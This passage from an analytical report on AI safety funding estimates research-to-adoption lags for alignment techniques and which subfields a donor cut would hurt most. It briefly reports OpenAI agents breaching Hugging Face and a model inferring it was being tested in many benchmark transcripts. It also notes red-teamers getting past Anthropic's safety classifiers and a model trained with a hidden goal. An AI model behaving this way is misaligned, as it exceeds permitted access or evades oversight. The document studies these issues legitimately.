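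The method also misses some losses. It leaves out vaccines and other biological drugs, and it can't trace a chain of discoveries. As Good Science Project points out, the patents on gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease don't cite Francisco Mojica's work on microbes in the early 1990s, though the treatments grew out of it. The method also doesn't count scientists who would never have trained without the funding.

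The low-scoring grants don't seem to have been useless. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy reports no evidence that links to at-risk grants were of lower quality. Sampat reviews other research that finds better-scoring grants lead to more patents, but a funder that cut only the worst-scoring grants would still lose work that people later used.

The Congressional Budget Office's *How Changes to Funding for the NIH and Changes in the FDA’s* (2025) estimates that a permanent 10% cut in the NIH's funding of outside laboratory research would reduce the number of drugs ready for human trials by 4.5%, with the full effect reached after 12 years. Trials and approval take about seven more years, so almost none of the loss would be visible after ten years. The country would lose one drug in the first decade, nine in the second and 20 in the third, out of roughly 440 per decade.

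If the loss grew in proportion, a 40% cut would eventually prevent 18% of new drugs, or about 100 of the 557. That is between the 65 and the 286, which is mildly reassuring. The Congressional Budget Office has not made such an estimate, because the largest recent fall in the NIH budget was 5% and a much deeper cut might work differently.

### The 17-year lag

Medical researchers often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach patients. The figure comes from Balas and Boren's 2000 paper *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. They took nine procedures, such as mammography and flu vaccination, and divided each one's current rate of use by the years since a landmark trial. On average, use had grown by 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would take 15.6 years to reach 50%, and adding publication time brings the total to about 17.

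Individual procedures vary widely around the average. If the usage figures date from 1997, the same method gives about 11 years for mammography and 26 for flu vaccination. The 50% endpoint is also a choice, and Balas and Boren themselves questioned whether reaching it should count as success.

Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that few measured the same thing. Three had arrived at 17 years by different routes. One traced advances in the care of newborn babies through four generations of citations, another measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and the third, by Balas and Boren, added up results from separate studies. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years for a single stage. Balas and Boren used the low end, and using the high end would raise their total to 23 years.

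Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, found that 77 of 135 recent papers citing Balas and Boren still repeated the 17-year figure. A newer estimate, described in *So what?*, averages 15 years across five cancer-control practices, with a range of 13 to 21.

The measured lag between research and use depends on the starting point. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, traced seven treatments and health policies from the point when someone had defined a clear intervention to their widespread introduction in Britain. The lags ran from 18 years for early treatment of schizophrenia to 49 for a talking therapy for depression. COVID-19 vaccines used methods that scientists had been developing for decades. They seem to break the pattern when the lag is measured from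 the emergence of the virus, as in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, which examines how 17 years might become 17 months.

Alignment has no equivalent of a ten-year clinical trial, and one company can adopt a technique without persuading thousands of doctors, so its lags should be much shorter. They are hard to define for the same reasons, though. In the histories below, "first paper" means the earliest to present the technique in roughly its present form, and "convincing test" means one that could have persuaded a developer to use it, but identifying either takes judgement.

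### Learning from human feedback

This technique trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried it on video games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second network learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

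P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

If the network scores two clips 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose the first. The system then trained to earn high scores. Because the network did the scoring, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

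OpenAI applied the method to language. In September 2020 its researchers reported that people preferred their model's summaries to ones written by humans, which was probably the first convincing test of the method for a practical product. In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained this way, called InstructGPT, the default for its business customers, and ChatGPT followed in November. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when answering from a supplied text.

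Some of the wait had nothing to do with money. In 2017 no language model was good enough to be worth training in this way, and GPT-3 didn't appear until 2020.

The 2017 paper had six authors, three at OpenAI and three at Google's DeepMind. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, and Open Philanthropy had granted it $30 million in general support three months before the paper appeared. Donors therefore probably paid for part of the research, though no public record shows how much. By 2022 OpenAI had a for-profit arm and a large investment from Microsoft.

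### Training on written principles

Collecting human judgements is slow, and the standards people apply are not written down. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method that starts from a short list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and then learns from the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI system judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and training then continues as it would with human feedback.

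The same paper contained the first convincing test. People judged the new model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and about as helpful. In March 2023, Anthropic released Claude, which it had trained partly in this way.

The three-month lag is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic was already developing Claude when it published the paper. Companies can use a method before announcing it, so publication dates can make the lag seem shorter than it was. Anthropic's investors paid for the work, so the funding counts as in-house even though FTX was one of them.

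### Classifiers that block dangerous requests

A classifier here is a separate model that checks what users ask and what the main model answers, and stops the exchange if it finds, say, instructions for making a chemical weapon. Simple filters for offensive text are older. Ouyang and colleagues mention 2020 work on blocking unsafe words in chatbots, and OpenAI offered developers a filter for harmful text in 2022. The hard part was stopping people who were trying to get round the filter.

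In January 2025 Anthropic published classifiers trained on artificial examples, which a language model had generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding one trick that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4% and refused few additional harmless requests. In a public trial that February, four people got past all eight levels. Anthropic added such classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

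Anthropic paid for the main research. Government institutes in Britain and the United States attacked versions of the classifiers and reported weaknesses, which Anthropic fixed. In 2022, Redwood Research, which depended on donors, had trained a classifier to catch story passages that described injuries, even when people tried to fool it. This was an early attempt at the same problem, but it is unclear how much Anthropic's team took from it.

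### Interpretability in audits before release

Interpretability took the longest to go from research to use. In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published the first of a series of articles that traced small circuits inside an image recognition network. Language models were harder to analyze because a single unit inside them responds to many unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders offered a way round this. They are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Many of these features match an idea people can recognise. In May 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in a version of Claude. When it amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation.

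That showed the features were real but not that anyone could use them to catch a misaligned model. In March 2025 Anthropic reported a better test, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. In September 2025 Anthropic used interpretability methods to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, apparently the first such audit of a leading model.

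By 2026, Anthropic regularly used these methods in its releases. One method, which turns a model's internal activity into readable text, suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of real use. Ordinary tests could miss this because the model doesn't always write it down.

OpenAI and Anthropic paid for most of this work, but outside funding clearly contributed. In September 2023, a group of mostly independent researchers showed that sparse autoencoders worked on small language models. The Long-Term Future Fund supported one of the researchers, Open Philanthropy supported another, and MATS had helped a third.

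### From first paper to first use

| Technique | First paper | First convincing test | First use | Lag from paper | Lag from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017 | September 2020 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months | 16 months |
| Written principles | December 2022 | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Classifiers | January 2025 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months | 4 months |
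| Interpretability audits | March 2020 | March 2025 | September 2025 | 5 years 6 months | 6 months |

A company used each technique within about 16 months of a convincing test. Most of the long lags came before that test, while researchers were turning an idea into something that worked.

The two techniques with short lags built on older ones. Training on written principles reuses most of the human feedback procedure, and the classifiers use an existing idea, generating examples from written rules. Measured from the 2017 paper, their lags are 5 years 9 months and 7 years 11 months. A new line of research took roughly four and a half to eight years to produce each of these techniques, while an improvement on an established line took a few months.

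The lag is longer when counted from the grant instead of the first paper. If experimental alignment work takes one to two years to go from grant to paper, as guessed earlier, the full lag is about five and a half to ten years for a new line of research and one to two and a half years for an improvement. Most of the new lines that the reference shock prevented would therefore have produced their first usable techniques in the second half of the decade. AI tools may shorten these lags, but we can't tell by how much from four past cases.

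Other starting points would give very different lags. Christiano and colleagues cite experiments on learning from human feedback that go back to 2009, and counting from those would make that lag about 13 years. The lag for interpretability audits is only two years if counted from the 2023 work on sparse autoencoders, but nearly 30 if counted from the 1990s neuroscience that inspired the autoencoders.

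The endpoint is also easier to reach than in medicine. Balas and Boren measured the lag until half of eligible patients received a procedure, whereas here the lag ends when one company first uses a technique. If the endpoint were half of the leading developers using interpretability in their audits, that lag might not be over yet.

### The techniques that never arrived

All four histories start from a technique that succeeded, which makes the lag look short. Suppose researchers publish ten methods in 2020. Developers adopt three of them, in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and two more in 2030 and 2035. The other five are never adopted, so they have no lag to measure. Someone who traces techniques backward in 2026 would find only the first three and calculate an average lag of three years. The true average for the five that are adopted is 6.8 years.

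Medical researchers have checked how much this matters by following research forward instead. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* describes a study of 101 papers, published in leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or form of prevention. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had reached a randomised trial and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed use, and only one was in wide use. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports that, for such discoveries that do lead to a highly cited study in people, the median time to the first one is 24 years.

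The problem is worse for alignment because the field is young. No method from 2017 can yet have a lag of more than nine years, so any that take longer to come into use are still missing from the record. A fairer study, which nobody seems to have done, would list every method that alignment researchers proposed in, say, 2018 and follow each one to the present. The list would include the proposal to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, along with many ideas that few people now remember.

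Of the discoveries in the 101 medical papers, those with an industry author were about ten times as likely to be tested in people. Companies may choose the most promising ideas, but they also have the means and motive to develop them further. An alignment method from a company has similar advantages, since its inventors can test it on the company's best models and talk to the people who decide what to release. The four techniques were developed mainly by companies, so the lag for outsiders' work is probably longer than theirs.

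### How much depended on outside funding

As with the drugs, the answer depends on whether one counts direct or indirect links. In one of the four cases, human feedback, donors probably paid for part of the first paper. Outside money also supported later work on interpretability and tests of the classifiers. Training on written principles has the weakest link to outside funding, mainly through the human feedback research it built on.

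These links don't prove that the techniques needed the money. DeepMind could have continued the work on human feedback without OpenAI, and academics had been studying the idea for years. Any company that wanted to sell a helpful chatbot had a strong reason to develop it. Anthropic would almost certainly have had sparse autoencoders anyway, since it published its own results only about three weeks after the independent group in 2023. But one member of that group had described the idea publicly in December 2022, which may have led Anthropic to do the work sooner.

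If the reference shock had begun in 2017, most of these techniques would probably still have appeared, some of them later. Human feedback is the least certain to have appeared, because a cut in donations could have hurt OpenAI before it had large investors. If the shock began in 2027, the companies would be much richer and their safety teams already at work, so techniques of this kind would be at even less risk.

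But tracing back from products favours techniques that companies wanted for their products. Human feedback made chatbots more useful, and classifiers let companies release powerful models with less risk of a scandal. Donors also pay for methods meant for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Such a method can't appear in a trace that starts from the models of 2026, even if developers badly need it in 2032.

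## Which alignment subfields a cut would damage most

If all outside funders cut back together, multi-agent safety would probably shrink fastest, because its grants are short. Theory would probably recover slowest, because few organisations employ theorists. Interpretability is well protected as long as AI companies keep paying for it.

### Five tests

The comparison uses five tests, and a high rating always means more risk from a cut:

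- Dependence on one donor: the risk is high if most of a subfield's outside funding comes from a single source.
- Takeover: the risk is high if AI companies and governments have little reason to continue the work.
- Leaders: nobody has counted the people who could run a research programme, so this test uses the number of staff at specialist organisations. Fewer than 20 is high risk, and 100 or more is low.
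- Computing and access: the risk is high if the work needs a lot of computing or models that only a company can provide.
- Unwritten knowledge: the risk is high if newcomers have to learn most of the work from people who already do it.

The staff numbers come from the list of organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. They are rough because the list puts each organisation in only one category. For instance, all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. Resolution, in the first row below, is a large new nonprofit for alignment theory. A dagger (†) marks a rating based mainly on judgement.

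| Subfield | One donor | Takeover | Leaders | Computing and access | Unwritten knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and agent foundations | High: Coefficient is Resolution's only funder | High: company research is mostly experimental | High: about 12 staff | Medium: proofs are cheap, automated research is not | High†: choosing good problems takes long mentoring |
| Interpretability | Low: companies, investors and governments also pay | Low: Anthropic uses it in audits | Low: about 120 staff | Medium†: small open models are enough for much of it | Low†: hundreds of papers and free tools |
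| Scalable oversight | Medium†: Coefficient and UK AISI both pay | Medium: useful in training, but OpenAI disbanded its main team | Medium†: no headcount, 164 conference papers | High†: needs strong models and human judges | Medium†: published methods, little practical experience |
| Evaluations | Low: several governments pay | Medium†: companies would be testing themselves | Low: about 100 staff | High: some tests need unreleased models | Medium†: code is shared, but designing tests takes practice |
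| Robustness | Low†: long part of ordinary machine learning | Low: companies need defences against misuse | Low†: no headcount, 584 conference papers | Medium†: attacks on small models are cheap | Low†: large published literature |
| Deceptive behaviour | Medium†: Coefficient funds Redwood, companies fund their own work | Low: Anthropic ran several of the main experiments | Medium†: 39 conference papers, plus company teams | High†: appears mainly in advanced models | Medium†: designing a fair test takes practice |
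| Control | High: Coefficient granted Redwood over $70m | Low: OpenAI already monitors its agents | High: about 11 staff, ten of them at Redwood | High†: realistic tests need companies' own systems | Medium†: young, but with published methods |
| Multi-agent safety | Medium: five funders, but one joint programme | Medium†: companies will mostly test their own agents | High: about 11 staff | Medium†: needs many models, but small ones will do | Medium†: draws on published game theory |

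Theory scores 9 out of 10 and control 7, counting one point for each medium rating and two for each high one. Scalable oversight and multi-agent safety each score 6, deceptive behaviour 5, evaluations 4, and interpretability and robustness 1 each.

Weighting the tests equally is arbitrary, and there is a good case for counting the takeover test twice, because losing a donor matters much less if a company would carry on the work. Control then ties with scalable oversight and multi-agent safety at 7, while theory rises to 11. Small differences in score mean little because over half of the ratings rest on judgement, but theory ranks first under either weighting.

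### Money and papers by subfield

A public dataset compiled in 2026 lists 79 grants for AI safety between 2005 and June 2026, worth $764 million in total. The paper counts below come from a separate project, which used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on its title and abstract. The project counted 2,328 safety papers.

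| Subfield | Listed grants | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | Specialist staff, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1m | 657 | about 120 |
| Robustness, including simulated attacks | no figure | 584 | no figure |
| Scalable oversight | no figure | 164 | no figure |
| Evaluations | $97m | 55 | about 100 |
| Multi-agent safety | no figure | 45 | about 11 |
| Deceptive behaviour | no figure | 39 | no figure |
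| Theory and agent foundations | no figure | 27 | about 12 |
| Control | at least $32m, to Redwood | 9 | about 11 |

The figure for interpretability can't accurately measure what the work costs, because it would mean that each conference paper cost about $1,600, roughly half of BlueDot's average rapid grant.

The dataset leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers. Assuming Anthropic's 40 people cost $500,000 each per year, that would be $20 million a year. The dataset also keeps investments separate from grants, so the total excludes the $50 million invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company.

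The dataset is also missing many grants. It lists $177 million from Coefficient Giving over its whole history, while Manifund counts $409 million in 2025 alone. *Announcing Trace* introduces a fuller database, which held more than 4,900 AI safety grants worth $3.5 billion by November 2026, though some amounts are estimates. General support for an organisation may also fund interpretability without being labelled that way.

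About two-thirds of the $97 million listed for evaluations consists of the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which also do other work. The figure excludes the £100 million for the British taskforce that became UK AISI, which employs half of the specialist evaluation staff. That money is listed under the training and support of researchers.

According to the dataset, interpretability produces 37 times as many papers as its grants would predict. But the dataset leaves out most of the money behind those papers, so this ratio doesn't show that interpretability is severely underfunded or that it hardly needs donors. The dataset is more useful for identifying who funds a subfield than for measuring how much they spend.

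The paper counts leave out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much alignment research appears, so there is surely more control research than the nine papers counted. They do show that much safety research happens outside the organisations that donors support. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. Even if the search missed some links, most of the 2026 papers would probably have appeared without alignment's usual donors. But many are close to ordinary machine learning, and they can't replace work that only a few specialists do.

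### Theory: more money from fewer sources

Agent foundations was once central to the field. In 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematics, including decision theory and how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. Around 2020, large neural networks began to look like the most likely route to advanced AI, and researchers and donors became more interested in experiments on real models. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of the events that the 2026 dataset records for 2005–2013 but only 6% for 2024–2026. The early period contains just nine events, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but other evidence also suggests a decline.

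Agent foundations depended heavily on one employer. MIRI had 10 of the 18 people listed in the field, so when it turned to policy in 2024, the field lost more than half of its listed specialists.

Alignment theory as a whole now has much more funding. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, which it calls its largest AI safety grant. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution hopes to have 40–80 staff within two years, three to seven times the number of theorists in the 2025 headcount.

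But the new money has made theory more dependent on one donor. Resolution's first staff came from UK AISI's alignment team, which the British government paid, and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Timaeus started in 2023 with $143,000 from four people who made grants through Manifund's platform, according to *Regranting in 2026*. The two groups used to have different funders, but Coefficient is now Resolution's only funder, though Resolution plans to find others later. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, had already given up a tenured university post to work on alignment, so he no longer has the protection that kept many physicists at work in the 1970s.

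AI companies would probably not hire many of these people to continue the same research. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders argue that company safety research has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim fits the division of labour that OpenAI describes.

The other employers are small or new. ARC is expanding, as is Simplex, a small group that studies how models represent the world. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. Its founders want to define safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet that definition, as cryptographers do with secure codes. Coefficient is also giving $10 million to an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. More employers would help displaced theorists only if those employers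 had different funders.

### Interpretability: companies and universities

Interpretability researchers have many more potential employers. The 2025 headcount includes ten organisations, among them Anthropic, university groups and start-ups. Anthropic already uses interpretability methods to check models before release, so it would have a practical reason to keep its team if donations fell.

Academics who study interpretability also have several sources of money. AI Forge, the American government programme, covers interpretability, control and robustness. Schmidt Sciences closed a call for interpretability projects in May 2026 but had announced no winners by November. Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, has set aside $5 million for safety research, including interpretability, at institutions in the United States and Britain.

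These sources would support some kinds of interpretability better than others. A start-up's investors expect a return, so it needs methods that customers will buy. Anthropic can study its own models in more detail than any outsider, but it can't provide an independent check on itself. After a cut, the number of interpretability papers might hardly change, but independent checks of company claims could become rarer. Early ideas could also lose funding, since small grants supported some of the independent researchers who tested sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023.

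### Evaluations: public money and private models

Evaluators depend less on Coefficient than theorists do, because governments pay for much of their work. UK AISI could continue testing models if Coefficient stopped funding the field, but if the British government closed UK AISI, about half of the specialist evaluators in the 2025 headcount would lose their employer at once.

A government can also redirect research without cutting its budget. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In early 2026, the British institute was reporting on whether models could carry out long attacks on computer networks. That work is valuable, but an institute concerned mainly with security may give evaluators less opportunity to study models' hidden goals.

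Company money for evaluations is not secure either. A fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had given $9.2 million for tests of biological, cyber and autonomous abilities by the end of 2025. It has named no new recipients in 2026, and Manifund thinks it is winding down.

Evaluators also need access to models, which money alone can't buy. Access can come quickly when a company wants an outside opinion, but the company decides whom to ask. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Resolution's founders expect companies to hold back some of their most advanced models for long periods and to share them only with outsiders who have very good security.

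Security costs would make a funding cut harder on small evaluators. Suppose that adequate security costs $2 million a year for an organisation of any size. An evaluator with a $20 million budget would spend 10% of it on security, or 20% if its budget halved. For an evaluator with a $5 million budget, the share would rise from 40% to 80%, leaving $500,000 for everything else. Several small groups could share a secure site, or one large group could take over their work, but then fewer independent evaluators would assess each company.

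### Multi-agent safety: one large call for proposals

Multi-agent safety has little dedicated funding. The main opportunity in 2026 was a joint call for proposals by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org. They offered up to $10 million in total, with awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. Applications closed in August, and the funders had not announced any winners by November 1.

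The call's five funders may not repeat it, though five look safer than one and none of them is Coefficient. If the average award is $500,000, the money will pay for about 20 projects, nearly all of which will end within two years of starting. A project that began in early 2027 could therefore run out of money in the first year or two of the reference shock, when other funders had little to spare.

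Macroscopic is another possible source of funding, because its interests include cooperation between advanced AI systems. But its only named AI programme is for governance, and it turns down most unsolicited proposals. UK AISI funds some related work through the Alignment Project, including research by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris on the rules and incentives around AI systems.

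Companies may do some of this research themselves, since many already run large teams of AI agents and want them to work well together. They have less reason to study how their agents interact with competitors' agents, because no single company would get the full benefit of preventing problems between them. Governments could pay for that work, but few have made it a priority.

### Shrinking fastest and recovering slowest

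"Fragile" can mean that a subfield shrinks quickly or that it takes a long time to recover, and one can happen without the other. Suppose subfield A loses 40 of its 100 researchers for three years, while subfield B loses 20 of its 100 for ten. A looks worse in the first year, but it loses 120 researcher-years of work, compared with 200 for B.

Multi-agent safety's short grants would run out early, but economists and computer scientists who study games and incentives would still have university jobs, and some could return when a new call for proposals opened. AI control staff would feel the cut later because Redwood's grant covers two years, and companies' interest in monitoring their agents should help the field recover.

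Theory is closer to B. Resolution's large grant would delay the damage, although independent theorists on small grants could lose their income within months. Recovery would be hard because so few people can train the next generation. Resolution's founders write that the judgement needed to choose good theorems and definitions comes from long experience and close mentoring. They don't plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and they admit that this could harm young researchers. If Resolution shrank, many qualified replacements for its staff would have to come from organisations that had suffered the same cut.

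The best reply is that theory has always survived on very little money. Bergemann and Morris hold posts at Yale and MIT that don't depend on alignment donors. The first round of the Alignment Project drew applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so there are many academics with some interest in the subject. A small fund for research on corrigibility, the problem of building AI that accepts correction, divided $132,000 among eight people in its first round. Others work on theory unpaid in their spare time. Timaeus started with $143,000 and became part of a $160 million organisation in about three years.

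AI models could make theory even cheaper. They can now do original mathematics, and have disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A theorist who once needed a team may soon be able to do more alone, though she would still have to decide which problems matter for safety.

This is good evidence that some theory would survive a cut, but weaker evidence that the subfield would recover quickly. Timaeus is known because it succeeded, and it grew while funding for the whole field was rising. Academics who joined for a grant may return to their usual topics when it ends. Unpaid theorists may keep an idea alive, but Resolution's founders think speed also matters. They want people from different branches of theory to work together daily and use large amounts of computing, because groups that exchange ideas every six months would have few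 chances to learn from one another before much more capable AI arrived.

The damage to theory therefore depends partly on how soon people need its results. If theory has 30 years to mature, a handful of professors could preserve most of its value through a bad decade. But if developers need it within five or ten years, a handful wouldn't be enough, and theory looks like the most fragile subfield. Academic physics recovered slowly, so a quick rebound is hard to count on.

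### When companies cut back too

The ranking also depends on who stops paying. The example below divides each subfield's money into private donations, government funding and company money, including money from investors and customers. Nobody has published these shares, so the ones used here are guesses chosen to fit the evidence above.

In the reference shock, donations and government funding halve while company funding holds steady. The second case removes all government funding and nothing else. In the third, a crash in AI shares halves donations and cuts company funding by a third, while government funding continues.

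| Subfield | Donations / government / companies | Loss in reference shock | Loss if governments withdraw | Loss in AI crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 75% / 20% / 5% | 48% | 20% | 39% |
| Multi-agent safety | 50% / 30% / 20% | 40% | 30% | 32% |
| Evaluations | 30% / 40% / 30% | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Interpretability | 20% / 10% / 70% | 15% | 10% | 33% |

Evaluations suffer most when governments withdraw funding and least in a crash that doesn't affect public budgets. Interpretability ranks last in damage in the reference shock but second in the crash, because company money was its main protection.

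Interpretability's place in the ranking depends on how far company funding falls. If company funding falls by x%, interpretability loses 10 + 0.7x per cent of its funding and theory loses 37.5 + 0.05x per cent. Interpretability loses a larger share than evaluations once company funding falls by more than 12.5%, a larger share than multi-agent safety above 30%, and a larger share than theory above about 42%. Slightly different funding shares would change these thresholds, but a subfield that relies on companies will always move up the ranking as company funding falls.

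Such a crash is unlikely in any one year but worth planning for. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One replied that Claude had estimated 10% and that their own estimate would, if anything, have been higher. Company safety budgets wouldn't necessarily fall as far as share prices.

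If companies stopped hiring in a crash, interpretability researchers who lost nonprofit jobs would have far fewer places to go. The hiring freeze would affect theorists less, because companies already had few jobs for them.

One person who replied to Chen suggested that funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI would advance more slowly. That seems reasonable for tests of new models, since companies would release fewer models. It is less convincing for theory, because slower progress would give theorists more time to produce something useful before anyone needed it. Funding them through a crash could be worth more than spending the same amount on them in a boom.

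## A year-by-year projection over ten years

In a simple projection of the reference shock, the number of researchers is lowest in years 3 to 5, and research output is lowest in years 4 to 6. New lines of research yield the fewest techniques in years 10 to 12, when funding has been back at its old level for at least three years. The projection uses four short equations that anyone can rerun in a spreadsheet, but several of their numbers are guesses.

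### Four equations

Year 0 is the last year before the shock, and year 1 is the first year of the shock. C(t) is the money funders commit in year t as a share of what they committed in year 0. In the reference shock, C(t) averages 75% in year 1, 50% in years 2 to 4, 62.5% in year 5 and 87.5% in year 6, and returns to 100% from year 7.

The projection starts with 1,000 researchers who depend on outside funding. P(t) is the number of posts that organisations can pay for in year t, and it follows commitments after a runway of r years:

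P(t) = 1,000 × C(t − r)

N(t) is the number of researchers. A share δ leave each year, and people who began training s years earlier become ready to work. Researchers do most of the mentoring, so the number who begin training is b for each researcher. Organisations can't employ more people than they can pay for, or more than there are, so N(t) is the lower of two numbers:

N(t) = min[ P(t), (1 − δ) × N(t − 1) + b × N(t − s) ]

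Q(t) is research output, set at 100 in year 0, and it follows the number of researchers after a publication delay of p years. U(t) is the flow of usable techniques from this research, also set at 100, and it follows output after a development delay of d years:

Q(t) = N(t − p) ÷ 10

U(t) = Q(t − d)

The third equation has some support, because papers at the 22 American universities fell by about the same percentage as researchers' total funding. The fourth has almost none, because nobody knows whether half as many papers lead to half as many techniques. U also leaves out everything AI companies develop from their own research.

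The central run assumes that δ is 5% and b is 0.3. These values fit the one growth rate available. With two years of training, they allow steady growth of at most 20% a year (because 1.2² = 0.95 × 1.2 + 0.3), and actual growth was 21% according to the September 2025 headcount. The projection also assumes that researchers who lose their posts never return. This is slightly too pessimistic, though few of the physicists who left in the 1970s seem to have returned.

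### How long each lag might be

All lags are in whole years.

| Lag | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway (r) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Assumed, from the length of published grants |
| Training (s) | 1 | 2 | 4 | Assumed; only the length of courses is measured |
| Publication (p) | 0 | 1 | 3 | Low and central assumed; high borrowed from American federal grants |
| Development, improvement on an established line (d) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Low measured in two company techniques; the rest assumed |
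| Development, new line of research (d) | 4 | 6 | 8 | Measured in a handful of past techniques |

If grants pay out evenly, the average dollar arrives 18 months into a three-year grant and six months into a one-year grant, so one year is a fair middle value for a field with both. The publication delay is shorter than the one to two years guessed earlier for the time between a grant and its papers, because that guess included the months a lab spends hiring and this delay is measured from when the researcher starts work. For improvements, the two company techniques took three or four months, and outsiders will usually need longer because they have to persuade a company to try their method.

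### The central run

| Year | New commitments | Funded posts | Researchers | Output | Techniques: improvements | Techniques: new lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 75% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50% | 750 | 750 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
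| 6 | 87.5% | 625 | 625 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 7 | 100% | 875 | 744 | 63 | 50 | 100 |
| 8 | 100% | 1,000 | 894 | 74 | 63 | 100 |
| 9 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 89 | 74 | 75 |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 89 | 50 |

Funding limits the number of researchers until year 6, and the supply of trained people limits it after that. In year 7, organisations can pay for 875 researchers but have only 744, which leaves 131 posts empty. Of those 744, 594 stay on from the 625 employed in year 6, and 150 are new researchers whom the 500 researchers of year 5 had started training. In year 8, 106 posts are empty.

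The shortfalls in the table add up to 2,487 researcher-years. The same total follows from the funding cut and the unfilled posts. Funders withhold 2.25 years' worth of commitments, which removes 2,250 researcher-years, and unfilled posts account for the other 237.

Paper output is a misleading measure of the shock because it lags behind funding and staffing. In year 2, a quarter of the researchers have left, but paper output is still normal. In year 6, funding has nearly recovered and organisations are hiring again, but paper output is at its lowest. By year 10, the field looks healthy on every measure except the number of techniques from new lines of research, which stays below normal until year 15.

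The dates change a great deal if all the lags are set to their low values or all to their high values. The table shows the years in which each quantity is lowest.

| Quantity | All lags low | Central | All lags high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2–4 | 3–5 | 4–6 |
| Output | 2–4 | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Techniques: improvements | 2–4 | 5–7 | 9–11 |
| Techniques: new lines | 6–8 | 10–12 | 15–17 |
| Researcher-years lost | 2,367 | 2,487 | 2,561 |

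Changing the lag hardly changes the total loss, because the lag mostly affects when posts are lost rather than how many. The number of people who start training matters much more. If b were 0.1 instead of 0.3, perhaps because students took the cut as a warning, the field could grow by less than 5% a year. It would have only 627 researchers in year 10, and the ten-year loss would rise to 3,875 researcher-years, 56% more than in the central run. A survey of how many people start training each year, and how many of them stay, would therefore improve the loss estimate more than better data on publication delays would.

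### What the loss is measured against

So far we have assumed that without the funding drop, the number of researchers would have stayed at 1,000. But the alignment field has been growing, and if that growth would have continued, the loss is much larger.

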